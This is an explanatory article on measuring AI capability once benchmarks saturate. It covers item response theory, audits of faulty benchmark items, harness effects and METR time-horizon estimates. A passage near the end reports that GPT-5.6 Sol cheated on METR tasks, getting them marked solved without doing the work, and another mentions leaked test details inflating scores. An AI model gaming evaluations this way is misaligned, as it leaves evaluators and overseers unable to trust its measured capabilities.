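# Measuring AI capability beyond a benchmark's ceiling

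## Benchmarks, items and the capability they are meant to measure

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, plus a procedure for running a model on them and marking its output. Each task is an *item*, and the usual score is the percentage the model gets right. Researchers use these scores to compare models and track progress from year to year. Developers and governments also use them when deciding which systems need stronger safeguards, as *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) notes.

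Comparing models by benchmark score works only if they get a fair number of items wrong. Once the strongest models solve nearly every item, which researchers call saturation, two models of quite different strength can get the same score. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), writing for METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, report that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. To judge how strong a model is after it saturates a benchmark, evaluators need to understand what a score is, why scores stop being informative, what else they can measure, and whether the combined evidence gives a sound estimate.

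### What goes into a score

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, break every evaluation into three operations. The evaluator selects items, scores the model's answer to each one, and aggregates the scores into a single number. Accuracy is the special case in which the evaluator uses every item, scores each answer 1 or 0, and takes the mean.

Items vary widely in size. In GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, an item is one question with four possible answers. In SWE-bench Verified, an item is a real problem report from a Python software project. The model has to change the project's code, and the grader then runs the project's tests. The model passes if the tests that failed before now succeed and no tests that succeeded before now fail.

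A language model only takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot attempt the second kind of item on its own. It needs software that shows it the files, runs the commands it writes, returns the output, and selects what to show it when the record grows too long to read at once. This software is called the *harness*, or often the "scaffold". *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the harness together.

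According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the research institute Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points, and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, another 2025 model, by up to 15. Even on GPQA Diamond, where the model only answers questions, the same model scored from 74% to 80% depending on the wording of the prompt and the setting that controls how random its output is. Scores varied most with the company hosting the model. GLM-4.6 reached about 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosts and less than 40% through others. The causes included truncated answers and wrongly transmitted settings, which are unrelated to the model's knowledge of science.

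Scores also depend on chance, because a model may solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. If a model solves an item in 75% of attempts and is given three, it passes about 98% of the time when one success is enough, but only about 42% of the time when all three must succeed. Both rules are in use, and Anthropic recommends the stricter one for products whose customers expect the same result every time. Readers therefore need to know the items, the harness and the counting rule to interpret a reported score.

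### Why a score is only evidence

Benchmarks are meant to measure a model's *capability*, which nobody observes directly. Evaluators observe only which items a particular model got right in a particular harness. They infer capability from those results, and they can overestimate or underestimate it.

A score can overstate capability when the benchmark's questions and answers have leaked into the model's training data, so that the model recalls what it should have worked out. It can also understate capability when an item is faulty. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a set of technical command-line tasks for agents. If an item asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the grader checks only one location, a competent agent can fail. In τ2-bench, which simulates customer service, the grader failed Claude Opus 4.5 on a flight-booking task after the model found a loophole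 in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) concludes that any attempt to model or predict performance has to distinguish benchmark results from capabilities. Social scientists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is named for. AI researchers have mostly not checked whether their benchmarks do. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, who found that more than half had a contested definition of what they were testing or no definition at all. For a little under half, the developers had published no argument or data showing that the benchmark measured what they claimed.

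*The Benchmark Trap* concludes that many benchmarks are "largely useless". The review doesn't support so strong a claim, since a benchmark without a published validation may still track something real. Comparing how benchmarks rank models is a more direct test of what they measure. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate capabilities, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that rankings agreed about as well across capability labels as within them. This is evidence against treating the labels as separate capabilities. The benchmarks may still be useful for measuring overall strength, because tests that rank models alike may all depend on a common factor, but the agreement could also arise because the models share much of their training data.

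So the evaluator needs to state an assumption about how capability produces right and wrong answers, and can then infer capability from the answers. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, argues for treating benchmark evaluation as this kind of statistical inference. The method most researchers use is much older than language models.

### Item response theory

Educational testers have long had to compare candidates who sat different versions of an exam, one of them harder than the other. Item response theory (IRT), which they developed from the 1950s onwards, is a statistical model that estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions together. Applied to AI, it treats each language model as a candidate and each benchmark item as a question. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model solves an item is

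$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a(\theta - b))}$$

Here θ (theta) is the model's capability, while *a* and *b* describe the item. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) explains the *difficulty*, *b*, as the capability at which models go from usually failing the item to usually passing it, and the *discrimination*, *a*, as how sharply the chance of success changes around that point. At θ = *b*, the formula gives exactly 50%. A model whose capability is half a unit above the item's difficulty solves it 82% of the time if *a* = 3, but only 56% of the time if *a* = 0.5. A model half a unit weaker solves it 50% of the time in both cases.

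Real items differ this much in discrimination. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the formula to the answers of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, the discriminations within each benchmark varied roughly tenfold, and statistical tests rejected the simpler version of IRT in which all items share one value of *a*. A very low value often suggests a problem with the item itself. Hofmann and colleagues found that many of their low-discrimination items had a wrong answer in the key, and there is no particular reason to expect better models to match a wrong key more often.

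Discrimination also seems to depend on the item's wording. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared estimates for the same school mathematics problems in several languages, and the values of *a* hardly agreed between languages (the average rank correlation was 0.10, where 1 would be perfect agreement). It would therefore be a mistake to treat *a* as a property of the underlying mathematics.

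The evaluator estimates θ, *a* and *b* from a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a right or wrong answer. A computer searches for the parameter values that fit the table best. The estimates of ability and difficulty depend on each other, since models count as strong when they solve hard items, and items count as hard when strong models miss them. Chess ratings work similarly, because players and their opponents are rated from the same games, and the ratings still stabilize.

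The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Only the difference θ − *b* enters the formula, so adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. Doubling them all and halving every *a* would not change any prediction either. A capability of 2 is therefore not "twice" a capability of 1, and the numbers have practical meaning only when someone ties them to familiar models or tasks.

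By solving the formula for θ, an evaluator can compare models that answered different items, which isn't possible with raw percentages. Suppose one model solves 80% of a set of easy items (*b* = −1) and another solves 50% of a set of hard ones (*b* = 1), with *a* = 1 throughout. The first model's θ is about 0.4 and the second's is 1, so the second model is more capable despite its lower score.

### The shape of the curve

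The probability of success, plotted against θ, forms an S-shaped curve. It is almost flat near its floor, rises around θ = *b*, and flattens again near its ceiling. A whole benchmark follows the same curve if its items are alike, and a similar curve if they are not too different.

On a benchmark of 100 items, all with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, a model of capability 0 has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly, so its expected score is 50%. A model of capability 2 has a chance of 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88, on each item, so its expected score is 88%. The table extends the calculation to lower capabilities. Its last column shows the expected scores if the same items were multiple choice with four options, in which case a model that knows nothing would still get about a quarter of them right by guessing.

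| Capability θ | Expected score without guessing | Expected score with four options |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.2% | 25.2% |
| −4 | 1.8% | 26.3% |
| −2 | 11.9% | 33.9% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 91.1% |

The models at −6 and −4 are as far apart in capability as the models at 0 and 2. That difference in capability produces a gap of 38 items out of 100 in the middle of the curve but fewer than two at the floor, where an evaluator could easily attribute the gap to luck. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the real example of OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable.

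In the middle of the curve, the score rises roughly in proportion to capability, as a casual reader might assume it always does. The rate depends on *a*. With *a* = 1, raising capability from 0 to 1 raises the expected score from 50% to 73%. A benchmark is most useful while current models are on this part of the curve, and Epoch AI points out that they pass through it quickly.

To allow for guessing, statisticians add a third item parameter, *c*, the chance that even a hopeless candidate gets the item right:

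$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + \exp(-a(\theta - b))}$$

With four equally tempting options, *c* is 0.25. The curve now starts at 25% instead of 0%, so the gap in success rate between capabilities 0 and 2 shrinks from 38 points to 29. The difficulty *b* is also no longer the capability at which a model succeeds half the time, because a model with θ = *b* now succeeds 62.5% of the time. In the comparison across languages, the estimates of *c* were consistently positively correlated, unlike those of *a*, and *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* takes this as a sign that some items have a floor regardless of the language the model reads them in. Adding *c* is not always worthwhile. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried it on their eight benchmarks, where models mostly write free replies, and by one standard measure it improved the fit on only one benchmark.

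### Capability as a single number

The θ from one benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing that benchmark, and two other ways of expressing capability have become common.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, introduced the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects the common misreading that it describes how long the model works on them.

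A *combined index* gives each model one capability number, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks, so that evaluators can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The most frequent example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* presents as a single scale for tracking models over time.

Like θ, both measures assume that one number per model is enough. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the ECI, say that this assumption is false and that they chose it for simplicity. Different models have different strengths and weaknesses. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) accounts for this by giving every model and every item a position on a two-dimensional map, in addition to the usual capability and difficulty. The closer an item is to a model on the map, the better the model's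 chance of solving it. Two models with the same overall capability can then do well on different items, which the plain formula rules out.

The choice of benchmarks can change which of two frontier models scores higher. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the ECI and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, the order reverses, with Fable 5.1 at 167 and Astra at 164.

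## Why scores stop separating models near the top

The S-shaped curve is as flat near its ceiling as near its floor. On a benchmark of 100 items, each with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, a model of capability 4 has an expected score of 98.2%, and a model of capability 6 has 99.8%. They differ by about one and a half items, while models of capability 0 and 2 differ by 38. Chance typically moves the score of the model at 4 by 1.3 items from run to run, so an evaluator who sees scores of 98 and 100 can't tell whether the models differ in capability or the gap is due to chance.

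### How much an answer reveals

Statisticians have a measure of how much an item helps to locate a model, which they call *information*. For a model of capability θ, one item supplies

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1 - P)$$

where *P* is the model's chance of solving it. The product *P*(1 − *P*) peaks at 0.25, when success and failure are equally likely, and shrinks towards zero as either becomes certain. If a strong model will almost surely solve an easy item, the evaluator learns almost nothing by watching it do so.

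The total information is the sum of the information from each item. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate of θ, is roughly one divided by the square root of that total. At capability 0, the 100 items supply 100 × 0.25 = 25 units, so the standard error is about 1/√25, or 0.2. The table shows the same calculation for stronger models, along with each model's chance of a perfect score.

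| Capability θ | Expected score | Total information | Standard error | Chance of 100 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0 | 0.20 | almost nil |
| 2 | 88.1% | 10.5 | 0.31 | almost nil |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.8 | 0.75 | 16% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.25 | 2.0 | 78% |

At capability 6, the standard error is as large as the gap between the two strongest models. Bringing it back down to 0.2 would take about 10,000 items of the same kind, but only 100 items of difficulty 6. More discriminating items don't solve the problem if they are too easy. An item with *a* = 2 supplies four times as much information as one with *a* = 1 when its difficulty matches the model's capability, but only about a thirteenth as much when the model is four units above it, because the steeper curve flattens sooner.

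### What a perfect score implies

Evaluators often estimate θ by choosing the value that makes the observed answers most probable, called the *maximum-likelihood estimate*. It is 3.9 for 98 right answers and 4.6 for 99, but there is no finite estimate for 100 because a higher capability always makes a perfect score more probable. The probability of solving all 100 items is *P* to the 100th power, which is 16% at a capability of 4, 78% at 6 and 97% at 8.

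An evaluator can still estimate capability after a perfect score by adding a *prior*, an assumption about which capabilities are plausible before anyone looks at the answers. If the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable capability is 3.4. With a standard deviation of 3, it is 5.2. The difference comes entirely from the prior, since the model and its answers are the same in both cases. Perfect scores do occur in practice. For example, OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark.

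### The hardest items and the faulty ones

Suppose the evaluator replaces ten of the 100 items with items of difficulty 6. A model of capability 0 will fail nearly all the new items, which supply about 0.1% of the information about that model. For a model of capability 6, they supply 92% of the information, and the standard error of its capability estimate drops from 2.0 to 0.6.

The estimate for a frontier model depends on whether a handful of items are sound, which may not be clear from the models' answers alone. Hofmann and colleagues found wrong answer keys by looking for items with low discrimination, but this only works if some models' answers match the key. When every model fails an item, the item may be very hard or its key may be wrong, and someone has to read it to find out.

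If three of the original 100 items have wrong answer keys, every very strong model scores about 97, because no model can be expected to match those keys. The *effective ceiling*, the highest score that sound work can earn, is then 97%. The formula converts 97% into a capability of ln(0.97/0.03), about 3.5, whether the true value is 8 or 80. It also gives a standard error of only 0.6, which makes the wrong estimate look fairly precise. The models with true capabilities of 4 and 6 get estimates of about 3.0 and 3.4, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 0.4.

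Wrong answer keys make up a growing share of the failures as models improve. On a 100-item benchmark, three items with wrong keys are 6% of the items a model fails when it scores 50%, and half of them when it scores 94%.

### What the audits found

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the items. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 items, out of 500, that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark.

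Most of the faults were tests that required details the task never stated. In one item, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem report doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests check for work outside the task description. One item describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three.

If the other 418 items are sound, the effective ceiling is about 84%, just above the best score at the time. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter the task description doesn't call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A score above the effective ceiling can therefore be a sign of leaked material, and it would be wrong to treat it as extra capability.

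OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, which covered that benchmark's 731 public tasks. Frontier models' scores on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, confirmed faults in 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers found faults in 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were faulty and withdrew its recommendation.

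The effective ceiling must be higher than the 70% left after subtracting 30% from 100%, since the best model had already passed that score. Some of the faults can raise a model's score. The engineers' most common complaint about 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had even more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version in June, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that 42% of the original problems had errors of some kind. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, scores then rose for all models, but rankings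 stayed broadly similar.

Among the strongest models, though, a single correction can matter. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an earlier correction, in January 2026, to two problems in the hardest tier. The grader for one problem was faulty, and the models found to have solved it were all versions of GPT-5 Pro or GPT-5.2. Epoch rewrote the other problem and gave it again to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. The faults had hidden a difference between the leading models and the rest that the hardest tier was meant to measure.

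Correcting the items raises the effective ceiling, but models can still approach it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and also score close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. This is stricter than common usage, in which "saturated" often means little more than that the scores look high. The paper applies its definition to 60 text-only benchmarks. If the top models are indistinguishable but score well below that level, the benchmark has *stagnated*, and it may become useful again when a new kind of model scores clearly higher than the rest. The definition doesn't include human performance, because models can pass the human average and still differ measurably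 from one another.

To measure the bunching at the top, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

$$S = \exp(-R^2), \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}$$

Here SE_Δ is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. If the top five models are much closer together than chance would explain, *R* is near 0 and the saturation index *S* is near 1. The index was 0.7 or more for 29 of the 60 benchmarks and 0.9 or more for 14 of those.

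The index covers only the first half of the definition, so this result does not mean that models have solved nearly half of all benchmarks. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index is 0.92. On LiveBench, whose developers regularly replace the questions, the top five are within about 1.1 points of each other at around 79%, and the index is 0.99. LiveBench has the higher index, although Akhtar and colleagues regard it as a case of stagnation.

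The figure of 29 also depends on the index's unusual use of the square root of a benchmark's item count in place of the count itself. Benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full count, even trivial gaps on the largest ones would count as significant. The index uses the square root to limit this, so it treats MATH-500 as if it had about 22 items. With the full 500, the one-point gap gives *R* = 1.4, and the index falls from 0.92 to 0.14, which counts as low saturation. Only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks stay in the same category when the full count is used. Their order is much more stable (a rank correlation of 0.92), so the index is more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

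Most of the features that developers expect to make a benchmark last showed no clear benefit across the 60 benchmarks studied. Keeping the test items private made no detectable difference, but only four benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit. Benchmarks with free-form answers lasted no longer than multiple-choice ones. Varied wording and low popularity didn't predict longevity either. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable, but they were 16 months younger on average, and their age explained most of the advantage. Expert-written benchmarks did better than others of similar age, although the two groups differed enough in age to leave some doubt.

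Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the past two years, 42.9% were saturated by this index, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age remained important when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly by construction, because more items make SE_Δ smaller, which lowers the index.

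Saturation can also be good news, because near-perfect scores on a valid benchmark with sound items mean that models can do the task.

### The ceiling depends on the harness

The same model can score far below a benchmark's ceiling in one harness and almost at it in another. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The model has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and its score depends on how few actions it takes compared with people. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two results for the model on the same day in September 2026. It scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

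Astra's 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. Its 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model doesn't lose earlier work. The 62.7% run used the maximum reasoning effort and the 99.9% run used a lower setting, but the gap is nearly as large at equal effort, since Astra scored 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness at the maximum setting.

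Across six effort settings, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. The same items therefore still distinguish stronger from weaker versions of Astra in the Standard harness but barely do so in the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had seen a similar effect two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The official harness had been deleting the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI has an interest in harnesses that raise its scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show that the effect is real.

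Comparing scores from different harnesses can greatly exaggerate progress. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, examines a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had also published. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement. ARC Prize now reports one score for comparing models under equal conditions and another for seeing what a model can do with its developer's own tools.

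### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Many safety decisions depend mainly on what a model can't do. A low score can support an *upper bound*, a level that the model's capability probably doesn't exceed, if two conditions hold. The test must be valid, meaning that the dangerous activity really requires the skills the model failed to show. The evaluators must also have made a serious attempt at *elicitation*, which means giving the model the tools, instructions and computing budget that bring out its best performance. Astra's score of 62.7% in ARC-AGI-3's games, for example, was not the limit of what it could do, because the same announcement also reported a better result.

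A score at the ceiling gives only a lower bound on a model's capability. On the benchmark of 100 equal items, a model with 50 right answers has a capability between about −0.4 and 0.4, with 95% confidence. If it answers all 100 correctly, we can conclude with the same confidence only that its capability is above about 3.5.

A lower bound on a model's ability doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* made this point about Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests released in July 2024. By that September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the score of about 79% that human experts achieved with internet access. A model that can do this may still be unable to help anyone build a weapon, but its developer can no longer use this test as evidence of that.

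Some safety researchers argue that benchmarks will soon be unable to provide upper bounds of this kind. Under their safety policies, developers justify releasing a model partly by showing that it falls short of dangerous capabilities, and for years they could point to its failures on hard benchmarks. Models now pass most of those benchmarks, and even METR's suite of long tasks is close to its limit. Replacements are expensive. Timing two skilled people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of expert work, and models might solve the tasks before the suite was ready. These researchers argue that if progress continues at its current pace, by the middle of 2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities.

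The researchers who make this argument don't expect other methods to fill the gap easily. It takes months to run a controlled study of how much a model helps people, and the developer may have released a newer model by then. Developers can survey their own staff, as Anthropic did with 16 researchers when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6, but outsiders have reason to distrust the answers. Independent auditors with access to a company's internal information would be more credible, but such arrangements are still at an early stage.

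Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) agrees that the traditional kind of benchmark is obsolete: a set of text-only, easily graded tasks that human experts can do in a few hours and models can't. It argues that many tasks can still challenge models if they aren't text-only, aren't easy to grade, or are beyond what experts can do in a few hours. When Epoch staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and gave models the manual, the best models identified the step that first used each part only about 40% of the time. Human judges can grade work that no program can mark, as the official judges did with AI solutions at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Evaluators can also set problems that no human has solved.

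In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, who build benchmarks there, respond to the problem of cost by arguing that larger budgets may be justified because knowing what AI can do becomes more valuable as AI improves. Burnham points out that GPQA took about two years to saturate and was still unsaturated when reasoning models arrived. He adds that even if models solve a benchmark on the day it is released, the result reduces uncertainty about what they can do. But Adamczewski says that models had saturated many of the early tasks for MirrorCode, a programming benchmark he designed to be very hard, before it came out.

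These replies make a good case that evaluators can keep building benchmarks that separate models, but a weaker case that benchmarks can set upper bounds on capability. A model that struggles with furniture manuals may still be able to help with a biological weapon, and a benchmark that models solve at once gives only a lower bound on what they can do. A benchmark's headroom can also disappear quickly. In May 2026 Epoch AI suggested ARC-AGI and other video-game benchmarks as examples of a format far from saturated, and four months later Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Provider Adapter harness.

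Harder tests also can't put a reassuring upper bound on a model that has the dangerous capability. A valid test would show that the model has it, so the developer would need to base its safety case on something other than the model's inability.

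## METR's time horizon at the limit of its tasks

METR can only locate a time horizon by observing models fail, so it needs tasks that are too long for the best models. With such tasks, the measure seems well suited to following models past the point where ordinary benchmarks saturate, because a time horizon, unlike a percentage score, has no maximum. In its February progress report, METR (2026) explained that most of the tasks behind its original estimates had taken people eight hours or less, and that it had to build longer ones as models improved.

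### From human times to a horizon

METR first determines how long each task takes a person. For its original suite of 169 tasks, it timed more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years of experience on average. Their attempts provided measured times for 148 of the tasks, and METR's researchers estimated the other 21. On the more demanding tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. METR bases a task's length on the successful attempts, so it reflects how long the task takes someone who manages to finish it.

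Each model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t))}$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the two-parameter formula of item response theory, with log₂ *h* as the capability and log₂ *t* as the difficulty. But METR assumes that the human time gives a task's difficulty, rather than estimating it from the models' answers. It also fits one slope per model instead of one per task.

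Because the formula uses logarithms, only the ratio of the times matters. If β is about 0.69, doubling the length of a task halves the model's odds of success, and the formula simplifies to *h*/(*h* + *t*). A model with a four-hour horizon then solves 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

### A crossing beyond the longest tasks

A suite with tasks of up to 16 hours is long enough for that model. It solves most of the short tasks and fails most of the long ones, so the 50% point lies in between. A stronger model may solve more than half of even the longest tasks. Its curve then never drops to 50% within the data, so the horizon is the length at which the curve would reach 50% if it kept falling in the same way.

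Suppose a suite contains only one-hour and eight-hour tasks, and a model solves 88% of the one-hour tasks. The table shows the horizon the formula gives for different success rates on the eight-hour tasks.

| Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 8-hour tasks | Fitted 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 25% | 3.8 hours |
| 88% | 30% | 4.3 hours |
| 88% | 35% | 4.9 hours |
| 88% | 68% | 28 hours |
| 88% | 73% | 64 hours |
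| 88% | 78% | 299 hours |

A difference of ten percentage points in success on the eight-hour tasks changes the horizon by about an hour in the first three rows, but raises it from just over a day to more than 12 days in the last three. If the suite had 31 eight-hour tasks, ten points would be about three tasks.

Running the model eight times on each task shows more precisely how often it solves those tasks, but not whether it would do as well on other tasks of the same length. METR's tasks also come in families of related tasks. Its March note on modelling choices counts about 230 tasks in about 80 families (METR, 2026). A model that has learnt the skill one family tests may well pass the whole family, so 31 long tasks give METR less information than 31 unrelated ones would.

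METR's confidence intervals for the strongest models stretch much further upwards than downwards. To calculate an interval, METR builds artificial suites by drawing task families at random, with some drawn more than once and others left out. It resamples the tasks in each family and the runs of each task in the same way, then fits the curve again. It repeats this process many times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval. If a model fails tasks in only a few families, some of the artificial suites will contain hardly any of those families and produce extremely long horizons, which raise the top of the interval.

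Having too few tasks can also distort the fitted curve at lengths below the suite's limit. *How to game the METR plot* counts only six tasks of two to four hours in the original suite, most of them from cybersecurity contests. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six, which pulled the curve below the success rates METR had measured on tasks of half an hour to two hours. The article suggests that Anthropic may have held back the model's cyber skills as a precaution, and points out that a developer could lengthen a model's horizon by training it on such contests.

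### The estimates of 2026

TH1.1, the suite that METR released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, of which 31 last eight hours or more and only five last 16 hours or more. On the original suite, the upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4.4 times the estimate. METR (2026) reports that TH1.1, which has more long tasks, brought it down to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the length of the other 26. In the original suite, it had measured times for 88% of the tasks.

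A month later, METR put the horizon of the new Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. In *AGI Progress Journal*, the blogger akimakimov compared this with the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released 56 days before Opus 4.6, and calculated a doubling time of 49 days. He or she concluded that Anthropic had probably made a specific breakthrough in designing or training the model.

METR corrected its calculation in March, and its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. GPT-5.2's horizon was about half of Opus 4.6's, or six hours, so the interval runs from slightly below that to 11 times as much. David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 is better than earlier models but that nobody can say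 by how much. Two such estimates are far too noisy to yield a doubling time as precise as 49 days, so that figure is not evidence of a breakthrough.

The choice of statistical method matters less than that of tasks. In a March note, METR found that capping task lengths at eight hours lowered 50% horizons by 10–15%, and it expected most estimates to stay within the published intervals under more complex statistical models. Both effects are small compared with an interval whose upper end is 13 times its lower end.

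In an informal poll, some METR staff gave an average probability of 68% to a time horizon above 16 hours at the end of 2026, and 29% to one above 32 hours. They put the chance that METR would still be reporting a comparable number by then at only about 60%, because it lacked tasks longer than eight hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, another forecaster's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. If the estimate for Opus 4.6 is right, it reached half of that by February.

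METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excitement on social media and METR's caution that measurements at this level are noisy. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls that worry a red herring, because METR's tasks still leave plenty of room at 80% or 95% success. He has a point about reliability, but measuring at a higher success rate doesn't show where the 50% horizon lies. That horizon matters because a model that can carry out a dangerous task half the time is already a serious concern.

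Cheating made the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol even harder to interpret. The model got some tasks marked as solved without doing the work they were meant to test. Its horizon is 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the attempts in which it cheated. The horizon is longer if a cheated pass counts as a success rather than a failure. For a weaker model, whose horizon falls in a range covered by plenty of tasks, the scoring rule might change the horizon by an hour or two. For Sol, the highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

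### Whether human time measures difficulty

All these horizons assume that doubling the time a task takes people makes it harder for a model by a fixed amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tests this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The paper uses item response theory and replaces METR's straight line between the logarithm of human time and difficulty with a *spline*, a curve made of smoothly joined pieces that can bend to fit the models' results.

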